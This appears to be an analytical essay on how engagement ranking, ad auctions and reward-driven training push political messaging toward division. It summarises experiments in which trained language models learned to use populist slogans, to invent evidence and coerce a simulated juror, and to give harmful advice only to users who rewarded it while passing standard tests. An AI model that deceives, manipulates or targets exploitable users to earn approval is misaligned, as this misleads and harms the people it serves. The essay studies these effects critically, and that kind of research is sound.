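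Facebook's own researchers also found that publishers and parties were shifting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism, according to Columbia Journalism Review, which cites the Journal. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in 2018 that the ranking rewarded divisive content and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. The Journal noted that BuzzFeed had a vested interest because its business depended on going viral. According to Newser's summary, Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce engagement.

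Facebook defended the change in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, saying that its goal was to improve people's experience by prioritizing posts that inspire interactions. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that ranking changes were not to blame for "the world's divisions", which had been growing for decades before such platforms existed, as News Media Alliance reports. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization in general, but the parties' complaint was narrower. Divisions could have started long before 2018, and the new ranking could still have led parties to post more attacks.

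The parties' testimony is limited evidence because they had a motive to blame Facebook for their own choices, and the published accounts don't compare their posts with what they would have written under the old ranking. But similar complaints came from several countries, and they match the audits in which engagement ranking promoted hostile posts. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) covers a study of American local parties, which found that the total shares of Republican posts roughly doubled compared with Democratic ones in the first half of 2019. The researchers thought Facebook's changes might be the reason but said it was difficult to know, and they measured shares rather than hostility.

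If the parties' account is accurate, the 2018 change increased hostility by altering both what people wrote and what the feed promoted. The effect on what people wrote is the editing term in Frank's version of the Price equation, and experiments that compare users' feeds do not measure it.

A party could rationally respond in this way even if attacks persuade a smaller share of the people who see them, provided the attacks reach enough additional voters. Suppose a policy post reaches 10,000 people and wins over 1% of them, while an attack reaches 30,000 and wins over 0.5%. The policy post gains 100 votes and the attack gains 150. The policy post would do better in a survey test, because the test shows each message to the same number of people.

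### Who sees a political advertisement

Campaigns can pay for reach, but the platform still influences who sees an ad. On Facebook, the campaign sets a budget and an audience, and an automatic auction decides which ad each user sees. Facebook says in its documentation that it subsidizes "relevant" ads, so an ad that a user is likely to respond to can beat one with a higher bid. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, spent about $13,700 on Facebook ads to test how this affects political messages.

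Researchers ran three Facebook advertisements with the same budget and target audience: one for Bernie Sanders, one for Donald Trump and a neutral one that encouraged people to vote. Facebook does not tell advertisers their viewers' politics, but it reports where viewers live. The researchers therefore uploaded lists of registered Democrats from one part of North Carolina and registered Republicans from the other, so that a viewer's location revealed their party. They then repeated the test with the areas swapped. Democrats made up 47% of the people who saw the neutral advertisement, about 69% of those who saw the Sanders one and 39% of those who saw the Trump one.

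In this test the researchers asked Facebook to find people likely to click, which might explain the skew. But the skew also appeared in later tests where they asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible and used its own categories of liberal and conservative users. It did not appear among people who had donated to campaigns, perhaps because Facebook had too little information about them.

Reaching users on the other side also cost more. On the first day of one test aimed at conservatives, a thousand views cost $10.98 for the Trump advertisement, $12.65 for the neutral one and $15.39 for the Sanders one. The gap widened as the campaigns ran out of the cheapest viewers to reach. After a week, reaching a thousand liberal users had cost $21 with the Sanders advertisement and more than $40 with the Trump one.

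Users' reactions could not fully explain the difference, because Facebook was predicting relevance partly from the content of the linked page before it could learn anything from those reactions. Ali and colleagues also ran three identical advertisements that sent every human visitor to the same voter information page. When Facebook's software inspected the links, however, their server showed it Trump's website, Sanders' website or a neutral page. Delivery was still skewed, and the version linked to Sanders cost 1.5 times as much as the Trump version to reach the same number of conservatives.

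This pricing can favour messages for supporters in three ways, most directly through cost. A budget of $420 reaches 20,000 people on the candidate's own side at $21 per thousand, or 10,500 on the other side at $40 per thousand. An advertisement aimed at opponents must therefore win almost twice as many votes per viewer to be worth the same money. Eldar and Hidir (2025), in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, conclude from a theoretical model that the best strategy may be to target groups that favour the opponent, but relevance pricing makes that strategy more expensive.

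The second way is through misleading feedback. If a campaign compares two drafts on Facebook, the platform may show them to different kinds of people. A conciliatory draft shown to sceptical voters could get fewer clicks than a partisan one shown to fans, even if it would have done better with any one audience. Campaign staff could then conclude that conciliation does not work. They would have trouble spotting the mistake because Facebook's reports did not break down results by political leaning.

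Skewed ad delivery could also act like the private channel in Glaeser and colleagues' model, where parties become more extreme because their supporters are more likely to hear them. If voters were spread evenly across the political spectrum and heard about a candidate only through ads delivered 69% to one side and 31% to the other, the model would put the candidate's position at 0.19 instead of 0. Real voters also hear from news media and opponents, which would reduce the effect.

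None of this establishes that Facebook's system favoured divisive tactics. Ali and colleagues did not vary the hostility of the messages, and the skew appeared even for advertisements that sold campaign merchandise, which need not be hostile. Their tests date from 2019 and used small budgets, although 82% of the political advertisements in Facebook's archive at the time had cost less than $100 each. More exposure to the other side would not necessarily reduce division. The paper cites research in which messages from opposing politicians made people more partisan.

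### Campaigns' use of AI in 2026

In the 2026 midterm elections, American campaigns used language models to write messages and talk to voters. A Washington Post analysis, excerpted by Slashdot, found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, despite the company's limits on campaign use. About 30 parties and political action committees had also reported payments. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said that most users were writing emails, advertisements and scripts. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57% of consultants said they used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier.

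More recently, campaigns have begun using language models to text with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) explains that a person usually writes the first text and a model takes over when the voter replies. The texting company Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025, and by July it had about half of the 100 clients it wanted for 2026. Another company, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It said 5% to 10% of people reply and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which works out to between 5 and 20 of every 1,000 voters texted.

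These companies measure success mainly by replies, conversation length and the information they collect. Convos advises campaigns to open with a short introduction and a question, which invites replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the systems record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. It gives the example of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who wanted voters to feel "seen and listened to". A bot that asks about someone's concerns may get more replies by being friendly than by attacking the other party. But a campaign that uses the answers to plan its messages relies mostly on the few people willing to text with a bot, who may be angrier or more partisan than other voters.

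NPR and CBS News describe bots that work from instructions and campaign-approved material. Neither describes a company training its model on replies or votes, so any tuning they describe is done by staff adjusting the instructions. Neither NPR nor the extracts from The Washington Post give figures for votes, turnout, donations or changes in belief. No outcome data from these deployments show whether the bots helped their candidates or became more divisive as campaigns adjusted them.

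Campaigns may next test messages on simulated voters, which would be much cheaper than surveys. *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that strategists from both parties, speaking at a Harvard event in September, predicted that pollsters would build "synthetic" groups to stand in for people who are hard to reach by phone. Sara Fagen, a Republican data consultant, expected that a campaign would eventually be able to tailor itself to each of 20 million people, though probably not by 2028. The strategists presented no evidence that a message chosen by simulated voters would win over real ones.

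## Language models trained on simulated audiences

A campaign could use simulated voters to train a model as well as to test its messages. A language model playing a voter can compare thousands of statements cheaply, providing enough feedback to retrain the model that writes them. Researchers have trained models this way in simulated elections, trials and chatbot conversations. These experiments are the most direct tests of whether rewarding a language model for success changes what it writes, because they compare its output on the same tasks before and after training. Their main weakness is that the audience is also a language model, and its choices may differ from those of real voters.

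### A simulated election

In October 2025, El and Zou published the experiment that comes closest to testing for divisive tactics. They trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the biographies of 1,024 American congressional candidates and tested them on 1,024 others. They instructed the models to write a one-paragraph campaign speech that was as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography.

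The model wrote two statements from each biography. Twenty simulated voters read both, wrote down their thoughts and voted for one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the voters, each with a different persona. El and Zou told the voters in the prompt that two candidates were running, although both statements promoted the same person.

El and Zou trained the model on the results in two ways. One was rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate the winning statement and the reasoning it had written beforehand. This training minimizes the loss L_RFT, the average of −log π for the winners, where π is the probability the model assigns to a text after reading the biography, a.

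This method ignores the voters' comments, which might explain that a statement opened well and ended badly. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict those comments:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ × average of Σ log π(t_i | a, m₁, m₂)

Here t_i is what voter i wrote about statements m₁ and m₂, the sum covers all 20 voters, and λ, which El and Zou set to 1, is the weight on the predictions. If several voters complained that a hospital message sounded like every other politician's, rejection fine-tuning would use only the fact that the message lost, whereas text feedback would also train the model to predict the complaint.

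The experiments, which also covered sales pitches and social media posts, together took about 75 hours of computing on advanced graphics processors. A well-funded campaign could easily afford that, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task.

### Populist rhetoric after training

El and Zou tested each trained model against its untrained version on the new biographies. A 50% win rate is a tie, so the gain is the number of percentage points above 50. They also repeated the experiment with different voters. The "biographical" voters had short life stories, while the "demographic" voters had only an age, a sex, a level of education, an income level and an urban or rural home.

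GPT-4o checked every statement for populist slogans, such as "the system is broken" or a call to "take back" something. It also checked for what El and Zou call disinformation, meaning any number or quantitative claim missing from the biography. The last two columns of the table show relative changes, so a rise from 20% to 22% of statements would appear as +10%.

| Voters | Model and training | Gain in win rate (points) | Populist rhetoric | Disinformation |
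|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographical | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | +12.5% | +22.3% |
| Biographical | Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 | +11.9% | +26.8% |
| Biographical | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 | +6.2% | +26.2% |
| Biographical | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | +8.5% | +26.2% |
| Demographic | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 4.0 | +24.5% | −12.0% |
| Demographic | Qwen, text feedback | 4.9 | +21.7% | +7.9% |
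| Demographic | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 5.5 | +14.3% | +2.0% |
| Demographic | Llama, text feedback | 7.1 | +16.8% | +2.0% |

Populist rhetoric increased in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. Disinformation increased consistently only with the biographical voters, and its average change with the demographic voters was zero.

The paper's abstract reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 12.5% more populist rhetoric and 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models. Llama gained 4.9 points with text feedback. The 12.5% and 22.3% increases came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The 12.5% is a relative increase. The share of Qwen's statements with populist language rose 3.3 percentage points, from 26.7% to 30.0%.

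In one of El and Zou's examples, training made a model's description of a candidate clearly more divisive. Before training, the model described the candidate as a father of three and a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After rejection fine-tuning, it described the candidate as running to "stand strong against the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". A differently trained version, which learned from text feedback, used the same phrase about the radical progressive left, so the phrase may well have come from the candidate's biography. If so, training taught the model to choose the most combative line available rather than to invent an attack, which would still make its statements more divisive.

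The size of the increase gives a rough idea of how much the simulated voters favoured populism. When 26.7% of statements are populist, about 39% of random pairs contain exactly one populist statement. For 30.0% of the winners to be populist, the populist statement must win about 58% of these mixed pairs. The same calculation gives 54% for Llama's rejection fine-tuning. The real win rates may be higher, because two statements from one biography are more alike than a random pair and the trained model may not have imitated the winners perfectly.

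The increase in populist statements can explain only part of the gain in votes. Even if each additional populist statement had won every vote instead of tying, a rise of 3.3 percentage points in their share would add at most 1.7 points to Qwen's win rate, which rose by 2.4. For Llama with text feedback, the maximum is 1 point out of 4.9. Populist wording might also have become stronger in statements that already contained some, which a yes-or-no check would miss. But most of Llama's gain probably came from other changes, so a campaign might be able to keep much of it while avoiding populist phrases.

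Retraining could also have changed the models' style regardless of the votes. El and Zou compared the retrained models with the untrained ones, but a model trained on randomly chosen statements would have been a better baseline. However, the relative increase in populism was about twice as large with the demographic voters as with the biographical ones. Retraining alone would not explain that difference, so the voters' choices probably mattered.

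The social media experiment rewarded posts for simulated likes, but it did not test for populism or hostility. After training with text feedback, invented numbers became more common in Qwen's posts, rising from 1.7% to 4.8%, but less common in Llama's, falling from 7.8% to 5.5%.

### Limits of the simulated election

The simulation had no rival candidate to defend the target of an attack or attack back. Every voter also had to vote, so a statement could not affect turnout. In the 100-voter example, differences in turnout between supporters and opponents decided whether an attack was worthwhile. Such differences cannot explain the rise in populism here, which must come from the voters' preferences or from retraining.

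One biographical persona used as a simulated voter is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and wants to get back to her aunt and uncle. Another is a bitter British actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Neither description mentions politics, and the demographic profiles don't include a party. The experiment therefore can't show how Democrats and Republicans would respond to an attack on either party, which is central to the question of out-group hostility.

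El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to real people, but only for sales. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is 6.2 points above an even split and close to the simulated gain of 5.9 points. This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can produce descriptions that people like, but not that people reward deception, because only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented a product. At that rate, about one of the 49 trained descriptions in the test would have contained a misrepresentation.

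### Real voters and populist messages

Experiments on real voters have produced different results on populism. Dai and Kustov (2023), in *The (in)effectiveness of populist rhetoric*, asked 1,004 Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates in their own party's primary. They used primaries because party loyalty would have decided most choices in a general election. Each candidate had a randomly assembled message, which could praise ordinary people, attack elites or reject compromise with opponents. The candidates' policies and backgrounds also varied at random.

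None of the populist features, separately or together, made a candidate significantly more or less likely to win, and Dai and Kustov ruled out effects of more than 4 percentage points in either direction. A policy on immigration or the economy that matched the respondent's party raised the chance of winning by 7 to 8 points. On the same scale, the 58% win rate implied by Qwen's training is an advantage of 8 points, about the same as that of a matching policy.

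This comparison is imprecise because Dai and Kustov varied populist features while holding everything else constant on average, whereas the simulated voters saw whole statements. Statements with populist phrases may also have been livelier or more specific. Still, the comparison is a reason to suspect that the voters GPT-4o-mini simulated liked populism more than real voters do.

A larger British experiment found that, on average, populist arguments lowered a candidate's rating and changed opinions on the issue no more than other arguments did. In *Winning Votes and Changing Minds*, Kollberg, Lauderdale and Wratil (2025) showed about 9,000 people an argument from a hypothetical candidate on one of nine issues. Participants rated the candidate and gave their own view of the issue before and after reading it.

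The averages hid differences between voters. Populist arguments were better than others at changing the views of people who already favoured the candidate, but worse among those who did not. People with strong populist attitudes did not penalize the candidate for using them, while people without those attitudes did so heavily. If these results apply to a model's messages, a model trained on the votes of the general public would learn to avoid populist arguments, while one rewarded for changing supporters' opinions would learn to use them.

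### Whether populism is misalignment

El and Zou treat populist rhetoric as misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or society want from it. They acknowledge that populism can reflect genuine public feeling, but argue that it often reduces complicated problems to slogans, undermines trust in institutions without evidence and divides society into "us" and "them". In their view, a model that adopts populist rhetoric only because it wins approval does not serve truth or democracy.

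Some populist claims are true, and some candidates are populists. The experiment's biography of David Kustoff, a Tennessee Republican, says he prosecuted public corruption and promises to challenge how things are done in Washington. A speech declaring that "the system is broken" would arguably be faithful to that biography. Removing such language would misrepresent a candidate like him, and adding it to a cautious administrator's speech to win votes would misrepresent that person. GPT-4o checked for populist language whether or not the biography supported it, so its check did not distinguish these cases.

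Populism can also be part of a policy argument. In a survey reported in The Nation (2026), researchers asked people, many of them rural, about political messages, including some the researchers had written themselves. Respondents said they would be substantially more likely to vote for Democrats who used populist economic messages than for Democrats who criticized Trump or warned about fascism. Respondents may have been drawn to the economic policies rather than the rhetoric, a problem that Dai and Kustov designed their experiment to avoid. Either way, a campaign that followed the survey would become more populist while attacking the opposing party's leader less.

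Whether populism is misalignment depends partly on who should decide what a campaign model says. El and Zou's count bears on the narrower question of whether training makes messages more divisive, but it measures this only approximately. "Fight for the people" and an attack on the "radical progressive left" both count as populist, though only the attack names an out-group. The 3.3-point rise could consist mostly of either kind.

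### A prosecutor rewarded for belief shift

A vote records only which message won, while belief shift also measures how much a message changed someone's mind. In an October 2026 study, Wei and colleagues used belief shift to train models that play prosecutors. The cases came from 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when a model invented evidence.

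The main experiments used two small Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen model as the juror. After each of the prosecutor's three arguments, the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 50%, and a stubborn one started at 10% and had instructions to change its mind reluctantly. The reward was the total change in this probability.

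Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model raised the stubborn juror's belief in guilt by 49 percentage points on average, and the 8-billion-parameter model by 37. After training, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%.

The models also became less honest and more coercive. Wei and colleagues list 11 misaligned strategies, such as inventing evidence, distorting real evidence, issuing threats and telling the juror what to believe. The average number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25%. With the stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one to more than six per trial. The 4-billion-parameter model ended up inventing evidence in nearly every trial with that juror, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral juror.

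In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model's output to the juror cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence and surveillance video from a pub, although the case comes from an archive that ends in 1913. The output also put the probability of guilt above 90% based on the evidence, which Wei and colleagues classify as coercion because it dictates the juror's conclusion.

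To find out which strategies the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 attempts to persuade the stubborn juror. A simple correlation between a strategy and the juror's final belief would be misleading, because some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments. They therefore subtracted the effects of both:

adjusted y = y − (effect of the prompt and model) − (effect of the case)

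adjusted x = x − (effect of the prompt and model) − (effect of the case)

r = correlation of adjusted x with adjusted y

Here y is the juror's final belief in guilt, and x is 1 if the prosecutor used the strategy and 0 otherwise. They estimated the effects separately for x and y. A positive r means the juror tended to be more convinced when the prosecutor used the strategy than in other attempts at the same case with the same prompt and model.

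Distorting evidence, dictating the juror's belief and inventing evidence had some of the strongest positive correlations, and training increased these three tactics the most, as the covariance condition predicts. Some legitimate strategies, including logical argument, also had positive correlations, so earning reward did not require dishonesty.

Some of the models' invented claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. The models were trained only to persuade, and as training went on, they became worse at recognizing their own false claims when asked about them. They made more errors when asked while still playing the prosecutor than when asked outside the trial. Teaching them to spot their false claims again did little to improve their behaviour in later trials.

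The courtroom also made lying unusually safe. Wei and colleagues told the juror that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence it presented was always true. There was no defence lawyer, and the juror could not check the record. Real voters can hear from an opponent or a journalist, so an invented claim may lose a campaign votes. The increase carried over to other simulated settings, where the same models tried to persuade a listener to view a house or change their diet, but that listener was also a language model.

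The study provides no direct evidence about hostility between groups. None of its 42 strategies covers attacks on an out-group, and the 31 classed as legitimate include appeals to loyalty, appeals to fear or anger, and language that creates a feeling of "we" and "us". If training had taught a model to win by making the juror angry at a group, the count of misaligned strategies might not have risen. The results are strong evidence that rewarding belief shift alone can increase deception and coercion. Hostility could increase in the same way if it changed listeners' minds, but the study did not test this.

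### Training for users' approval

An earlier experiment rewarded approval instead of persuasion. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, now an old and small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Over several rounds, they trained the model to make replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely.

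In one setting, users asked about politically controversial topics in ways that revealed their opinions. The model tended to agree with them before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly, even with the most extreme views. In the hospital example, a user who asked why the other party wants patients to die might get a reply that endorsed the accusation, while a user on the other side might get the opposite reply. Both users would be pleased, but their views could move further apart. The researchers measured agreement with extreme positions, but not hostility or the effect on users' beliefs.

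A model can also learn to behave differently with different people. In simulated therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful advice, such as encouragement to use drugs. The model learned to recognize those users from hints that they were gullible or dependent, and it gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the model before this training. A political chatbot could learn to be hostile only with users who reward hostility, and its average reply would look harmless.

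The experiment showed that a model learns through training to find and exploit users who reward bad behaviour, if such users exist. It could not show how common they are, because the researchers designed these simulated users to reward it. The model had already been through safety training, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

Training for persuasion can also make a model more likely to try to persuade people unprompted. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on harmless persuasive texts. After training, it did this on conspiracy topics 59% of the time, up from 23%. On controversial topics, the rate barely changed from 78%. These rates don't measure how divisive the model's arguments were.

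### Differences between simulated and real audiences

Campaign researchers are debating how far to trust simulated voters. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) discussed with two researchers when campaigns can use simulated evidence and how it might affect the relationship between politicians and the public. In Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, the Democratic pollster John Hagner said that using simulated voters amounts to asking a machine to confirm what you already believe, and that any campaigns doing so were keeping very quiet about it.

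Language models may exaggerate the partisans they simulate. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared real social media users' replies with replies that models wrote while imitating those users. About 5% of the real replies were toxic. Larger models in particular often wrote replies more toxic than the real tweets the researchers had given them as examples. A campaign that trained a model on simulated voters like these could teach it to make attacks that real supporters would find excessive. El and Zou's simulated voters had no stated party, so this exaggeration may not have affected their results, but a campaign would almost certainly give its own a party.

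More information about voters does not reliably make simulations more accurate. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes attempts to improve simulated Americans with voter records, more data on attitudes and a newer model. These changes improved predictions of voting in the 2026 midterms but made estimates of Trump's approval rating worse. Simulated answers about immigration remained far from those of real people in every version. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in finding that simulations fail. Still, errors on immigration would matter a great deal for a system that learns which divisive issues win votes.

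Simulated audiences also don't reward hostility consistently. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network of AI agents. Accounts that posted toxic content got 0.2 standard deviations more engagement than other accounts. But 80% of the toxic accounts got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones. A system that promoted the most popular accounts would spread more toxicity, but one that picked whichever kind of post got each account more engagement would usually pick non-toxic posts.

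Training can also produce smaller gains with real people than with simulated ones. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested models on 835 Americans in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that rarely refused requests but still declined to write more persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally to prefer whichever of two arguments for the same claim had changed real readers' opinions more.

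Participants read texts on ten political and social issues, such as whether to expand the Supreme Court, and gave their opinions before and after. The model trained on persuasive arguments changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than the one trained only on conspiracy websites. The final stage added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that choosing replies with a reward model made two open-source models more persuasive, while training them to imitate persuasive dialogues did not. Dalmiere and colleagues' study had about 167 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from the final stage.

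## Language models persuading real people

A real listener's change of opinion is closer to a vote than any other success signal a campaign could give a language model. Since 2024, researchers have measured such changes in conversations between models and tens of thousands of people. In the largest experiments, factual claims persuaded people better than stories, careful listening or appeals to group membership. But those experiments did not measure hostility to an out-group, and they mostly tested strategies researchers had chosen in advance. They show that a model can persuade people without divisive tactics, but not that a model tuned to persuade would avoid them.

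### A reward model trained on real listeners

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these studies between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 British adults. Most of them talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions, such as cutting carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. These participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The study measured persuasion as the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

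The reward model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, cut off at each turn, to predict from the conversation so far how persuasive the whole would be. At every turn it chose among 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment. For example, a voter might doubt that the county can afford its hospital. If the model predicts final support of 64 after a budget figure, 61 after a patient's story and 58 after an attack on the other party, it chooses the budget figure.

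The two open-source Llama models gained 2.32 points on top of a base effect of 7.3. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the smaller one rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on a base of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter much. For the same reason, choosing among replies would do little to increase hostility in a model that almost never writes an attack.

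A developer's ordinary training can affect persuasiveness more than this kind of tuning does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points.

### Facts compared with other strategies

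The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Another told the model to present new facts and evidence, a third to tell stories, and a fourth to argue like a professional debater. The moral reframing instruction told it to find out the listener's moral values and present the position as upholding them. The deep canvassing instruction told it to ask open questions and listen before arguing. The group norms instruction told it to establish that it and the listener belonged to the same community, then stress that others in that community agreed. The last instruction let the model choose among all these strategies.

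| Instruction | Effect compared with the plain instruction (points) | Factual claims per conversation in the last experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Free choice of strategy | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Group norms | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Plain instruction | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

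The group norms instruction is the study's nearest equivalent to an identity appeal. On average it was no more persuasive than the plain instruction, and in the last experiment, which used the strongest models, it did 0.9 points worse. This is evidence against the idea that identity appeals are especially persuasive, at least when a chatbot makes them to strangers. The appeals praised a shared community and didn't attack anyone, so the study didn't test how listeners would react to contempt for another group. The debate instruction listed 13 rhetorical devices, including an appeal to populism, but the experiment did not test any of them separately.

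Across the eight instructions, persuasion rose with information density. The correlation was 0.77, but with so few instructions the plausible range was 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The group norms instruction was an exception. In the last experiment, it produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain instruction but persuaded people less. Claims about what other people think may be less persuasive than claims about the policy.

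Information density also explains only part of the reward model's effect. Using it to choose replies added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, this would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The estimate is rough because the 0.3 comes from comparing instructions, not individual replies, but the reward model probably favoured other features too. The researchers' measures of claims and accuracy would not have detected a preference for hostile replies.

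The reward model also couldn't choose between strategies. The model writing the replies already had an instruction to follow one strategy, so all 12 or 20 candidates used it. If the instruction was to tell a story, the reward model could only choose among stories. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a system free to choose across strategies would persuade better. Judging by the table, it would mostly use facts. But none of the eight instructions asked for an attack on opponents, so the experiment can't show whether attacks would persuade better than facts.

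Personalization added only 0.43 points to a base of 8.5, and no version of it added more than one point. Some versions gave the system the listener's ideology and party as well as the reasons for their opinion. If arguments aimed at one party's supporters had worked much better than general ones, a reward model given the listener's party should have produced a larger gain. The small effect agrees with Hackenburg and Margetts' earlier finding that GPT-4's tailored messages had no advantage.

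Different tactics predict success in debates between people. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) analysed 3,051 posts, dating from 2016 or earlier, from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and award a badge to anyone who changes it. The researchers used a language model to label the replies. Concessions and empathy predicted success, while challenging the other person's assumptions and changing the subject predicted failure. Appeals to logic and evidence had a small negative relationship with success. The study grouped personal attacks with emotional language and rhetorical questions in a rare category that had no detectable relationship with success.

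These are correlations, and people may concede more to someone who already seems open to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned strategies at random, so their result is better evidence that facts change minds. Listening and conceding might also mean more coming from a person than from a model. Neither study suggests that hostility helps.

### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

The most persuasive systems were also among the least accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Training them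 to imitate persuasive dialogues raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them more persuasive.

The researchers estimated that a system combining the best model, instruction, training and personalization would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average system in the study.

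False claims might have caused the extra persuasion or been a by-product of making more claims. Two tests favour the by-product explanation. In the first, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive. This test is weak because the instruction changed accuracy so little. In the second, the researchers compared all the experimental conditions and found that, after accounting for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

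Frank's equation implies that tuning can still increase such a by-product. A model rewarded for shifting beliefs learns to make more claims, and it may run out of true ones. Wei and colleagues found a stronger link between fabrication and success, but they had told their simulated juror that all the prosecutor's evidence was true.

If falsehoods don't make a model more persuasive, a developer could penalize them without making it less persuasive, as long as the model can find enough true claims. Nobody has tested whether hostility is also a by-product that adds nothing to persuasion.

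### Debaters, canvassers and voters

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters and professional canvassers, in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, while the AI models moved them by about 13. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, moved them by 6.9 points.

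The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI. Without limits, the AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers made it write at a similar speed and length.

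The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. Because this result is based on group averages, the number of claims may predict one person's reaction much less well. The restriction also changed speed and length, but when Hackenburg and colleagues compared the number of claims with the number of words, claims had the stronger relationship with persuasion.

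Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which again suggests that rewarding a system for shifting beliefs would do little to discourage false claims.

In this study, the researchers told the AI to provide information because that had worked best in 2025, so the AI did not discover the strategy itself. The human persuaders could argue as they liked, and in 71% of conversations they reported relying more on stories, shared values or questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

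The last experiment measured success by how much of a £1 bonus listeners donated to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. This shows that an appeal can raise money without the deception or villains used in many of the political emails described earlier. But a children's charity has no opposing party to attack, and the listeners were giving away a bonus they had just received.

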